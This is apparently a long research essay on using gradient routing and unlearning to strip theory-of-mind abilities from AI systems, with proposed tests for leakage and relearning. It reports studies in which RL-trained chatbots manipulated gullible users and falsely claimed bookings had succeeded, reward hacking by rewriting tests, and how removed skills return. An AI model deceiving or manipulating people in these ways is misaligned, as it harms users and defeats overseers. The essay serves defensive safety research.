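GRAFT keeps the original model frozen, so deleting the adapter could at best return a language model to the understanding of people it had before reward training.

In an appendix, Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities from dispositions. A capability is the processing a behaviour requires, such as finding the shortest path to a red tile. A disposition is the processing that determines whether the agent goes there. They expect dispositions to be easy to route, but after deletion the rest of the network may have to act in situations that the deleted part used to handle, and further training could bring the disposition back. Entanglement makes capabilities harder to separate, but once one has been deleted, a developer can safely train what remains.

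The grid agent and GRAFT experiments seem to have removed mainly dispositions rather than capabilities. The grid agent's diamond expert still receives the ghost's position as input, and nobody has shown that Qwen3-8B forgot how to rewrite a test. Mind-modelling, as its critics describe it, is a capability. GRAFT would be better suited to a developer who settled for removing the system's inclination to exploit information about its user, though the system would still have its model of the user.

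### Models of partners and users in trained agents

Reward can produce something like a model of another agent. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained small agents from scratch in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. It was rewarded only for the soup. The network had a memory but no component for representing partners.

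The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a partner's two speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. They worked best for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs, and much worse for agents that had met the same range of partners but couldn't influence them.

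Representing a cook's speed is the nearest thing to mind-modelling learned from reward alone, though speed isn't a belief or an intention, and an agent could represent an oven's speed in the same way. Since these agents began with no knowledge of anyone, a developer could in principle route everything they learned about others.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge. Some users were gullible or dependent and approved of encouragement, while the rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to encourage them and to give the others sound advice. At that proportion, its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic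 language were no different from before this training.

Training may have mostly taught Llama to take advantage of gullible users rather than to model them, since it could probably recognize a gullible person already and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It might also have learned to connect certain phrases in a user's background with certain replies. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off.

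### What could replace the monitor's flag

GRAFT's monitor can detect a rewritten test because it appears in the transcript. A harmful reply to a gullible user is also visible, so a developer could route those episodes to the deletable adapter. But to give everyone else good advice, the model has to judge that they aren't gullible. The episodes with good advice look proper, so they would also update the kept adapter, and the judgement could end up there.

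Even harmful replies can be hard to recognize. In another setting, Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When a second language model screened out harmful episodes from training, the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of the booking, and the screening often missed this.

Other signals might do better. Nobody seems to have used any of them for gradient routing, so their use for this purpose is conjecture.

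The simplest criterion for routing is whether another agent is present. A developer could route every episode with a partner to the removable part and anchor the kept adapter on episodes without one. In the soup game, this would also send most of what the agent learned about cooperative cooking to the removable part. A narrower contrast would keep the kitchen the same and change only the partner. Episodes with varied partners would train the removable part, and episodes with one unchanging partner would anchor the kept adapter, since there is little to learn about a partner who never changes. This contrast would be imperfect, because Mon-Williams and colleagues' probes could read some information about partners even from agents that had trained with only one.

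A developer who trains an assistant with simulated users could have two different users make the same request and compare the replies. A large difference would show that the reply depended on the user, even if neither transcript looked suspicious alone. The comparison would also flag many harmless adjustments, such as a longer explanation for a beginner. Flagging them is correct if the aim is to remove all mind-modelling, and it shows what the assistant could lose.

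A developer could use probes to look directly for a private model of the user, but the probes' accuracy can mislead. In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues predicted users' age, gender, education and social status from the internal vectors of Llama-2-Chat-13B, with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the predictions with a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation, and got almost the same accuracy. A developer who routed episodes with such a probe might therefore only be sorting them by vocabulary, though this result doesn't rule out a user model. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes for users' demographic groups beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers.

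Tracing the neurons behind an inference would be more specific. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) did this for a model's inference of a user's gender. The user mentioned a fact about themselves, such as a liking for heavy weights, and asked for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article, which had a gender field for the model to fill in. The method works backwards from the model's output, so it can't trace a private inference, which doesn't appear there.

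In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) present what may be the most useful tool for this purpose, built to both read and change a model's beliefs about its user. To train it, they let a frozen model read a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability of each answer. One small matrix compresses the model's internal vector at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers. A second matrix adds those numbers to the vectors of another copy of the model, which has seen only the question. Training adjusts the two matrices until both copies give the same answers.

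Changing the 128 numbers flipped 78 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a chosen alternative, such as from male to female. A change of the same size calculated from the full internal vector flipped 21 per cent, and a random one 13 per cent. The edits weren't very precise, because answers about other attributes also changed 37 per cent of the time. Changing what the model inferred about a user's intent also changed whether it refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same.

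A developer could use this to measure how much a reply depends on the model's picture of the user:

dependence = log-probability of the reply − its log-probability with the 128 numbers set to their average

If the two log-probabilities are −40 and −46, the reply is about 400 times less likely without the specific picture of this user, and the episode would go to the removable adapter. If they are −40 and −40.1, that picture hardly affected the reply. The difference measures whether the model used the information, which a probe's accuracy does not.

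The method still relies on the model's answers to questions about the user, and *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* points out that such answers don't always match what is happening inside the model. The method also covers only the 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues chose, and a model of an overseer might concern something else, such as which mistakes she tends to overlook. The training would also alter the internal vectors that the two matrices were fitted to, so the developer would have to refit the matrices from time to time.

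The soup game looks like the best place to try routing on signals of this kind. The experimenter sets each partner's speeds, so they can check directly whether a signal picks out the episodes in which the agent uses what it has learned about its partner. With a real user, the experimenter has no known values to check against.

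## Measuring what leaked into the rest of the network

Deleting the designated parameters removes only what the network learned there. Leakage is what the network learned about the target capability in its other parameters, and a developer can't see it by inspecting the weights. Researchers have estimated it by comparing losses, examining gradients, and trying to reteach the capability after deletion. They measured it for Spanish, biology and similar subjects, so their results apply to mind-modelling only by analogy.

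### How absorption works

Any labelling scheme will miss some forget data, and the missed examples train the whole network. Absorption is the main reason to hope that they do little harm. A network with two weights is enough to show the idea:

output = (w₁ + w₂) × input

Here w₁ is an ordinary weight and w₂ is the designated one. The input is always 1, the target is 1, and both weights start at 0.2, so the output, w₁ + w₂, is 0.4 and the error is 0.6. Suppose training begins with labelled forget data, which can change only w₂. This raises w₂ to 0.8 and the error falls to zero. If unlabelled examples of the same task come next, their gradient is zero, so w₁ stays at 0.2. Deleting w₂ then leaves an output of 0.2, the same as w₁ alone gave before training. Without masks, both weights rise to 0.5, and deleting w₂ leaves an output of 0.5.

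In real training, labelled and unlabelled examples arrive mixed together. The designated weight learns from all of them and the ordinary weight only from the unlabelled ones. If u is the unlabelled share and the training steps are small, then

final w₁ = 0.2 + 0.6 × u ÷ (1 + u)

| Forget examples without a label | Ordinary weight, kept | Designated weight, deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
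| 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So absorption is only partial here, and it weakens as more labels are missing, but it still works much better than filtering. A filter would discard the labelled examples and train both weights on the rest, leaving nothing to delete afterwards. With enough training, even a few missed examples would bring the output to 1.

Cloud and colleagues proposed that something similar happens in real networks. In the designated region, labelled examples create features that are useful for a wider range of text. Those features then reduce the prediction error on related unlabelled text, so the network doesn't learn the same features elsewhere.

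This can happen only if the designated region is active when the network processes unlabelled text. In DEMix it isn't, because each document passes through a single expert in each layer. In the two-weight example, unlabelled data would use w₁ alone and train it to 1. Cloud and colleagues tried DEMix on their stories about trees and forests with some of the labels missing. Deleting the expert for those stories made the model better at predicting them, because the other expert had trained on much more text, including all the unlabelled tree stories. A design like MiCRo, which also sends each token to one expert, would depend on its router to send unlabelled passages to the right place.

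The two-weight example leaves out most of what makes mind-modelling difficult. It treats the capability as a single number, so the network learns the same thing from every training example. In a real network, designated weights trained on stories about moved objects may not help predict a flatterer's letter. If they don't, the errors on the letter would also train the ordinary weights.

The example also has no retain data, which SGTM uses to train the ordinary weights alone. Unlike a real designated region, w₂ can grow as large as necessary.

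### Counting leakage in tokens

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in the experiment with English and Spanish stories. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve from the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. They then took an SGTM model after deletion and found the point on the curve with the same loss, interpolating between the two nearest models:

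leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for that loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

In the worked case, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is therefore 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from a missed token just as an ordinary model would. With up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage in this 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02.

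These figures probably understate the leakage somewhat. Shilov and colleagues left out their usual correction for words that deletion makes extremely unlikely, to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. The SGTM model was also slightly worse at English, so some of its weakness in Spanish probably reflects being worse at stories in general. But SGTM clearly beat filtering in the corrected results too, so the true figure is unlikely to be close to 1.

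Shilov and colleagues compared models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters and found that the larger models leaked less at every level of missing labels. They kept the designated region at one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer, so its share of the MLP neurons shrank from an eighth to a thirty-second as the models grew. The drop in leakage despite this smaller share is encouraging.

However, leakage is a ratio, and the amount of text grew with the model. The largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, on batches of the same size, so a given share of missed stories contained about eight times as many tokens. Unless leakage fell to an eighth of its value in the smallest model, the ordinary weights of the largest model learned more Spanish in total. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious examples needed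 to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, and they infer that filters must become more accurate with scale. If the number also stays constant for examples that get past gradient masks, the total leaked matters more than the ratio.

For mind-modelling, the total could be large. Suppose a developer trains on a trillion tokens and leaves 100 billion tokens of mental content unlabelled. At a leakage of 0.007, the ordinary weights would learn as much as an ordinary model does from 700 million tokens, or 7 million 100-token stories about people acting on their beliefs.

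Forget data can also affect a network without any gradient. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), on removable parameters in a retrieval model, gives the example of batch normalization. A batch normalization layer keeps running averages of the values that pass through it, and forget data changes those averages even when masks block every gradient. The retrieval model's main network and most language models have no such layers, but a developer who confines what a game-playing agent learns about its partners should check for them.

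### Which weights an unlabelled example changes

If absorption is real, an unlabelled Spanish story should mostly change the designated weights. To test this, Shilov and colleagues took an SGTM model trained with complete labels, gave it new stories in both languages without any masks, and computed the gradients. The ordinary weights greatly outnumber the designated ones, so they divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights it applied to.

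The gradients and weight updates are consistent with absorption. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated weights than in the ordinary ones, and English stories did the opposite. The designated weights also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

The evidence is weaker for the ordinary weights, which the developer keeps. Unlabelled Spanish stories produced updates to these weights that were only slightly smaller than those from English stories. Shilov and colleagues note that this seems inconsistent with how little missing labels harm the model, and suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. For example, a Spanish story might change the ordinary weights to reflect that lost dogs in children's stories usually come home, which is equally useful in English.

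The test also measured gradients in a finished model, so it can't detect what leaked early in training, when the designated weights encode too little to absorb anything. The pattern may not be general, since Ward and colleagues mostly didn't find it.

Measuring direction would be more informative. Let g be the gradient that an unlabelled example produces in the ordinary weights, and let d be the gradient of the forget loss in those same weights once the designated ones are gone. Under the simple update rule, and for a small step,

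change in forget loss after deletion ≈ −learning rate × (g · d)

If the update g is (3, 4) and the forbidden skill's direction d is (4, −3), their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so a large update leaks nothing. If d is also (3, 4), the dot product is 25, and the same update goes entirely into the forbidden skill. Adding up these dot products over training would show when the leakage happened and which examples caused it. For mind-modelling, that could reveal which kinds of passage had been left unlabelled.

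### Training with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues withheld half of the labels from a model of 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM ran each unlabelled batch through the core and all four modules and updated them all, so the modules could absorb it.

On the removed subjects, adapters did no better than filtering, and their compute ratio was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. GRAM's ratio was therefore 0.25 below that of adapters on the removed subjects but only 0.03 below that of filtering on general text, so most of its loss is specific to the removed subjects.

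This is the best evidence that routing still works with missing labels in realistic text, although Roland and colleagues had to change the design to get it. They shrank each module from about a tenth of an ordinary MLP to 1.25 per cent, and the core to 95 per cent, because GRAM otherwise performed poorly in this setting. A developer working on mind-modelling would have to find suitable sizes again. The researchers attribute the result to absorption but say they haven't investigated the mechanism directly.

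As in the Spanish experiment, the unlabelled examples resembled the labelled ones. Cloud and colleagues' "California" experiment suggests that absorption can extend to related material, but nobody has measured how much leaks when the labels miss particular kinds of passages.

### How quickly the capability returns

A low score after deletion might mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but can't use it. Relearning tests try to distinguish these by fine-tuning the model on data it was meant to forget. If the knowledge is still there, the score should recover quickly.

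In Shilov and colleagues' test, the Wikipedia models needed these amounts of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The Wikipedia dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles, so SGTM needed about two-thirds that many to catch up. An attacker who trains on that much data is teaching the model biology more than recovering the removed knowledge.

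Roland and colleagues instead fixed the amount of forget data and measured how much of the capability returned. For their 800-million-parameter model, they used 512 passages per subject, or about 0.5 million tokens. That is 1.3 per cent of what the original training contained on each subject, and about as much biology as two steps of Shilov and colleagues' test. They fine-tuned the model on these passages for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, the comparison method, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about forget data.

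A similar test on the smaller story models used 128 passages per topic. The scores are compute ratios on the removed topics, so an ordinary model would score 1:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

In the same story models, fine-tuning restored the removed topics more fully when forget data had also trained the core. With an auxiliary spread of 0, which keeps labelled forget data out of the core, the removed topics reached 0.78 after fine-tuning. With a spread of 1, where all of that data also trained the core, they rose from 0.89 after deletion to 0.97 after fine-tuning, an almost complete recovery.

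A fixed budget is suited to testing what a user with little data could do, and Roland and colleagues describe their test as a model of such an attacker. They expect that someone with much more data could partly restore even a filtered model. The full curve would be more useful for an AI that its developers worry may manipulate them, because such a system may keep learning from people for as long as it is in use.

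### When a damaged model looks like a successful removal

A model that has become worse at everything will also fail a test of the deleted capability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes how gradient ascent, which trains a finished model to do badly on the data it should forget, can ruin the model's general abilities if the training isn't restrained. Even when the unlearning looks successful on standard measures, the method may only have moved the knowledge around inside the network.

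Routing can also seem more effective than it is if the model has become worse at other tasks. When Cloud and colleagues labelled every tree story, their method seemed to resist retraining better than RMU did, but the two were about equal after correcting for how much worse their model had become at other stories. A forget score therefore means little without a score on retained abilities. Routing's advantage when some labels are missing is more convincing.

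Relearning tests don't fully solve this problem, because a badly damaged model may also be slow to learn. In the story experiment, fine-tuning raised DEMix's score on removed topics only from 0.26 to 0.30, but DEMix had learned very little overall.

The SGTM model also finished training with slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the relearning test with filtered models that they had stopped early, after 8,000 or 8,500 of 9,689 steps, when their general loss was about the same as the SGTM model's. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its loss fell faster at first and then followed the weakly filtered model's, which the researchers think suggests that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially. This comparison is fairer than the one with fully trained filtered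 models, and SGTM still does well in it.

The correction for extremely low probabilities, called calibration, raises the scores of words that deletion has made too improbable everywhere. Suppose deletion leaves the word "enzyme" with a probability of 0.0001 wherever it belongs, a loss of 9.2. If raising its score everywhere brings that probability to 0.02, the loss drops to 3.9. The correction adds no information about where "enzyme" belongs, so the remaining loss is a better measure of missing knowledge than the original, which greatly overstated it. Shilov and colleagues gave retain data a hundred times the weight of forget data when they fitted the adjustments, so that the correction wouldn't harm predictions on other text.

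Two models can also have the same average loss but make their errors in different places. If one model has a loss of 2 on 95 tokens and 22 on another five, its average is 3, the same as that of a second model with a loss of 3 on every token. Only the second model has become worse at the subject as a whole. SGTM's higher loss on biology was spread broadly.

For mind-modelling, a broad rise in loss would be a bad sign, because it would probably mean the model had lost the general ability to read stories. In the story about Tom and his keys, only the word "bowl" in the answer clearly depends on his belief. If deletion raises the loss on that word by 3 in a passage of 100 tokens, the average rises by only 0.03, which a researcher could easily miss. So the researcher should mark in advance the words that clearly depend on a belief, and report the loss on them separately.

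Ablating random weights is another useful control, and the studies of localizers and of REX used it. It is harder to interpret in a network trained with SGTM, because SGTM trains the ordinary weights to work without the designated ones but not without each other. Deleting some of the ordinary weights could therefore do a lot of damage wherever the capability is stored. Cloud and colleagues' control model, which had extra neurons but no routing, avoids this problem, but it may never have come to rely on those neurons.

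A fairer comparison would include a placebo deletion. The developer could designate a second region of the same size, route a random sample of ordinary text to it, and delete that region from a copy of the finished network. Any loss of mind-modelling in that copy would be an effect of deletion in general, so only the additional loss from deleting the mind-modelling region would count as removal.

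### Why Spanish is an easy case

SGTM's leakage measure counts only what the network learned from forget data that the labels missed. That was enough for Spanish, because the English stories taught the model practically no Spanish. The curve started at the high loss of an ordinary model trained only on English, which left plenty of room to detect leakage.

A model trained only on text labelled as retain data might already answer most questions about beliefs correctly, because nearly everything people write shows someone acting on beliefs. If an SGTM model had the same score after deletion, its leakage would be 0, since the retain-only model matches it without any forget tokens. That measurement would be correct, but the SGTM model could still model minds. A developer therefore has to report the model's score after deletion as well as the leakage ratio.

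Spanish also gives the network strong cues about which weights to use, because its words and grammar differ from English in almost every sentence. Features learned from labelled Spanish therefore help with unlabelled Spanish but hardly ever with English. Passages that depend on a belief lack such clear cues, because they use the same words as passages that don't. The ordinary weights will also have learned entity tracking from retain data, so training is less likely to build a separate version in the designated weights, and deleting those weights removes less.

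Biology is a somewhat closer comparison because other Wikipedia articles contain some of it. But most articles on football clubs or medieval kings contain no biology, though they are full of people who want things, expect things and misjudge one another.

### A test plan for mind-modelling

Nobody seems to have measured this kind of leakage, but a researcher could do so by comparing five models of the same size: an ordinary model, a routed model before deletion, the routed model after deletion, a copy of the routed model with only the placebo region deleted, and a model trained on text filtered with the same labels. Repeating the training runs several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

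The tests would begin with false-belief stories and matched stories that need no belief. The question about Tom's keys has two natural partners. One uses the same story but asks where the keys are now. The other replaces Tom with a printed list of where things are kept, which nobody updated after Mia moved the keys, and asks which place the list gives for them. The score that matters is

specific drop = drop on belief questions − drop on matched questions

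If deletion lowers accuracy from 85 to 55 per cent on belief questions and from 90 to 84 per cent on matched questions, the specific drop is 30 − 6 = 24 points. If the placebo deletion gives a specific drop of 4 points, about 20 of those 24 points are due to removing the designated region.

Wrong answers can also help show what a network is unable to do. A network that can follow events but not beliefs should answer that Tom will look in the drawer, where the keys really are. It would score close to zero on false beliefs and close to 100 per cent on true ones. A network that can't follow the story would guess, and score about 50 per cent on both. If the first network also gave the keys' present location when asked about the outdated list, it might simply be biased towards the latest location, so its low score on false beliefs would be weak evidence that it can't follow beliefs.

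The stories should vary in which container they mention first, and some should contain no mental words. The researcher should also include passages that the labels probably missed, such as tactful letters, sales talk and negotiations. If the network fails the textbook stories but passes these, the deletion would have removed only the abilities the labels described, leaving the ones that worried the developer.

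A network that answers wrongly may still represent Tom's belief, so the researcher would train probes on its internal vectors to predict where Tom thinks the keys are. The probes should be simple, because a powerful one could infer the belief from vectors that encode only that Tom left and the keys moved. They should also be more accurate than a classifier given only the words of the story, and work on stories with different rooms, objects and names.

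If a probe succeeds, the next step is to change the vector along the direction the probe found and check whether the network's answer changes. If it does, that is good evidence that the ordinary weights still represent the belief and use it. If the answer stays the same, the information is present but unused, and a little training might be enough to connect it to the answers.

Stories test only what a network does with text. A small change to the soup game could test whether an agent takes a partner's beliefs into account when predicting its moves. The partner puts an onion on a counter and leaves the kitchen, the onion moves to another counter, and the partner returns. The agent must then predict the partner's next step. If it has no model of the partner's belief, it should expect the partner to walk towards the onion's new place. As a control, the kitchen could contain a cart that follows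 a route programmed before the onion moved. An agent that predicts the cart correctly but the partner incorrectly would have lost an ability fairly specific to predicting other agents. The experimenter controls what the partner has seen, so the right answer is always known.

The relearning test comes last because fine-tuning changes the models. The researcher would fine-tune each model on increasing numbers of stories about moved objects, perhaps 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. After each stage, the researcher would test it on other kinds of material, such as conversations in which one speaker missed something, because testing on the same kind of story would mostly measure how fast the model learns the format. The comparison would include a filtered model whose training was stopped early, at the same general loss as the routed model. Without it, a routed model that relearns slowly because it is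 weaker overall could be mistaken for one in which little knowledge of minds had leaked.

The comparison with the filtered model matters most. If the routed model recovers after 100 stories and the filtered one needs 10,000, knowledge of minds has leaked past the masks, and better masks or a larger designated region might help. If both recover after 100, changing the masks is unlikely to help much, because the retain data has taught the network nearly everything the skill requires.

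## What the model loses, and how mind-modelling could return

If a developer deletes the designated parameters and the network passes every test of removal, the developer still has to do without whatever mind-modelling was useful for and keep the ability from returning. How hard this is depends on the system's job, because a program that searches for proofs needs far less understanding of people than an assistant does.

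### Work that depends on knowing the user

Programming calls for mind-modelling because a request for code often leaves out most of what the user wants. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a coding agent a partner that only models the user. The partner stores full records of past sessions, a summary of what the user wanted in each, and an overall profile of the user's habits. The coding agent can query it about what the user probably means.

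The researchers tested the pair on 500 real software problems, replacing the original descriptions with vague requests. GPT-5 played the users, following 15 profiles based on recorded sessions with human developers. Some of these simulated users would answer only one question, and might refuse to answer if the agent asked too many at once. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the pair solved 59.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 18.1 per cent for the coding agent alone. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4 and 13.5.) On a second benchmark, with vague requests but no past sessions to consult, the scores were 63.4 and 51.9 per cent.

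These gaps don't measure how much deleting mind-modelling would hurt performance. The coding agent that worked alone was an ordinary language model that could think about its user, so a model without that ability might do even worse. On the other hand, some of the gain probably came from the notes on past sessions, which could help any system able to read them.

Seventeen professional developers also used the pair in their own work for three weeks, and fully or partly accepted 86 per cent of its 174 suggestions. One suggestion was to keep the edits minimal. A system that knew nothing about minds could follow that instruction if somebody else supplied it, but working out that this user would want minimal edits is harder. The review of earlier work in *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) similarly reports that agents that lack the context behind an instruction tend to take it literally, and fail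 when it is incomplete or ambiguous.

Nobody seems to have measured the loss on most other tasks, so it remains a matter of argument. To explain something well, a system has to judge what the reader already knows. To negotiate, it has to estimate the other side's limit and what the other side believes about the system's limit. Reading takes some of the same skill. In a laboratory protocol, "leave overnight" means roughly twelve hours, but a system that can't infer what the author meant might conclude only that the step has to happen at night.

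A system limited to engineering or mathematics could still do a lot. It could search for a proof of a formally stated theorem, or redesign a bracket to be lighter but still carry a given load, because a program can check the result without modelling what anyone wanted. But people would have to write the complete specification, and the system would be poor at noticing when it wasn't what they meant. The system would also be poor at judging which theorems mathematicians would find interesting, or whether a correct proof was clear.

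Some of the losses affect safety. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that much safety research relies on an AI to infer human values from what people say, do and approve of, rather than trying to write those values down. A network without mind-modelling could hardly use such methods. In the studies of toxic-text filtering that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. The same problem could easily arise here, since a system that can't represent a user's intentions will struggle to recognize when the user is lying about them.

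### The dispute over performance

The removal method itself carries a penalty, and people have disagreed about its size since Cloud and colleagues announced gradient routing in 2024. In the online discussion that followed, one sympathetic reader was unsure whether the penalty for such methods could ever fall below a factor of ten, but thought their descendants might become essential to AI safety by 2030. Another doubted that the developers of leading models would accept the penalty. This reader argued that researchers had tried modular training before and that it had never caught on, because a single combined network can share its parameters among tasks in whatever way works best.

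The researchers agreed that their method had hurt performance a lot in the experiment on children's stories. They expected masking parameters instead of activations to help. One of them put the chance of finding a much more stable version that hurt performance less at about 40 per cent, and saw no point in training larger models without it.

Later results suggest that this bet paid off, at least for narrow subjects. If the tenfold cost refers to training compute, we can compare it with the published figures:

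compute needed to catch up ≈ 1 ÷ compute ratio

Shilov and colleagues report that their method slows training on general knowledge by 6 per cent. That is a ratio of 0.94, so their model would need about 1.06 times the compute. Roland and colleagues got the same ratio on ordinary stories. Both results are far from a ratio of 0.1, which would mean needing ten times the compute.

The argument about sharing is stronger against removing mind-modelling. Virology shares little with English grammar beyond the language itself, but a model tracks what Tom believes with much of the machinery it uses to track where his keys are. Shilov and colleagues measured a penalty of 38 per cent on the subjects closest to biology, which means it takes about 1.6 times the compute to reach the same performance. Fiction, news and conversation are at least as close to mind-modelling as medicine is to biology, so 1.6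 seems a more realistic starting point than 1.06, and the true figure could be much higher.

Extra compute also can't make up for every loss. A developer can train a routed network for longer until it predicts steel prices as well as an ordinary one, but if the network then learns to negotiate as well as an ordinary one, the removal has failed. The early dispute was about the drawbacks of the method itself, which are separate from the drawbacks of lacking the ability. Roland and colleagues add that building their modules into a production system would take considerable effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid, a practical drawback that no ratio captures.

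### Restoring the skill through the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this undermines removal even when the removal is perfect. If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, and X a question about the forbidden subject, then a suitable prompt can make

M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

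Their example is a model that has the concepts of cats, tigers and zebras. It defines a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it keeps "big" and "striped" because they are part of its definition of a zebra, so a user can restore the concept of a tiger by describing one in a single sentence. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model would lose its concept of a zebra.

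Shumailov and colleagues offer only an argument, but O'Brien and colleagues tested something similar on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

That test shows that a prompt can restore a fact, since the models only had to read the answer in the abstract. No passage contains the answer to every question that a skill lets a model answer, but a prompt can contain a procedure. For stories about moved objects, three instructions might be enough: keep a separate list for each character of where things are; change the list only when that character sees or hears of a change; expect the character to look for things where that list places them. A network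 that can track objects has everything it needs to follow this procedure, much as the model that knew about cats and stripes had what it needed for tigers.

The procedure would not help much with tact or flattery. Knowing that a proud man may resent an offer of help depends on many loose regularities about people, too many to fit in a few sentences, though a long prompt full of examples could hold more of them. The tests in the previous section could easily be extended to give the ablated model no help, then the three sentences, then a hundred worked examples, and compare which kinds of question it can answer in each case. If the three sentences restore its performance on textbook false-belief stories but not on negotiations, then deletion has achieved more than a high score on those stories would suggest.

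Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. A filter can look for virology, but it can't remove evidence about people from a conversation with a person. O'Brien and colleagues had some success with another defence, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal vectors. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer, although no defence held once the researchers combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Circuit breaking for mental content would presumably stop the model from understanding a bug report that says users think the button saves their work.

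O'Brien and colleagues also note that a model that can answer only after a search gives limited help to an attacker, who could have done the same search. This is reassuring about misuse, but not about the risk that the AI will manipulate its overseer, because in that case the AI itself benefits from what it reads.

### Rebuilding it from general reasoning

The system might work out the procedure without being given it. A thermostat has a reading, a target, and a rule that turns the heating on when the reading falls below the target. If its sensor sticks, it acts on the old reading. Anyone who understands this can predict what a thermostat will do when its reading is wrong, and could make a first attempt at predicting Tom in the same way, by replacing the reading with a belief and the target with a desire. Software engineers deal with the same structure whenever one computer keeps an outdated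 copy of another's data. A network would need these ideas to do engineering competently, so a developer couldn't delete them.

Working backwards from behaviour to its causes is also a general skill. Bayes' rule applies to a person as it does to a faulty pump:

p(goal | action) = p(action | goal) × p(goal) ÷ p(action)

Suppose a visitor in a station is equally likely to want coffee or the exit. The café is to the left, so a visitor who wants coffee turns left nine times in ten, and one who wants the exit turns left three times in ten. If the visitor turns left, the probability that she wants coffee is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A plan of the station provides most of the information needed for this calculation. The same rule applies to judging whether a colleague's silence means anger or tiredness, but there the probabilities have to come from experience of people, either in the training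 data or after release.

I therefore expect general reasoning to restore the prediction of simple, purposeful behaviour first, and the reading of moods and relationships slowly, if at all. This counts against the hope of some gradient routing researchers that removing a few central concepts about humanity would seriously limit a model's reasoning about people while leaving most of its training useful. Removing them might do so for a while, but these concepts are central only if the network can't build substitutes for them from other parts.

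Arbital's entry on the behaviourist genie considers two designs, one of which is an AI that does not improve itself and whose algorithms the designers fully understand. Even with this design, they would have to keep the AI from "spilling over" and building models of humans somewhere they hadn't approved. Human monitors could check each new subject the system proposes to model, but if it proposed a new way of modelling humans every second, they would face 86,400 proposals a day.

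### Pressure from goals and further training

There is also a general argument that a system will tend to recover this ability because it is useful. People control money, access and the off switch, so they affect how well a system does at almost any task carried out among them. Whatever its goal, a system that predicts people better can choose better actions, so both its own planning and any further training will push it towards modelling them.

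How much a system gains from modelling minds depends on the task. Suppose it must submit one of two equally likely designs to an engineer who will approve only one of them. Without a model of her, it succeeds half the time. A model that predicts her choice correctly 80 per cent of the time raises its success rate by 30 percentage points. But if she has published her rule, which is to approve whichever design passes a load test, the system can run the test itself and gains nothing from modelling her mind. The argument therefore applies only when people's reactions matter and depend on something the system can't find out more simply.

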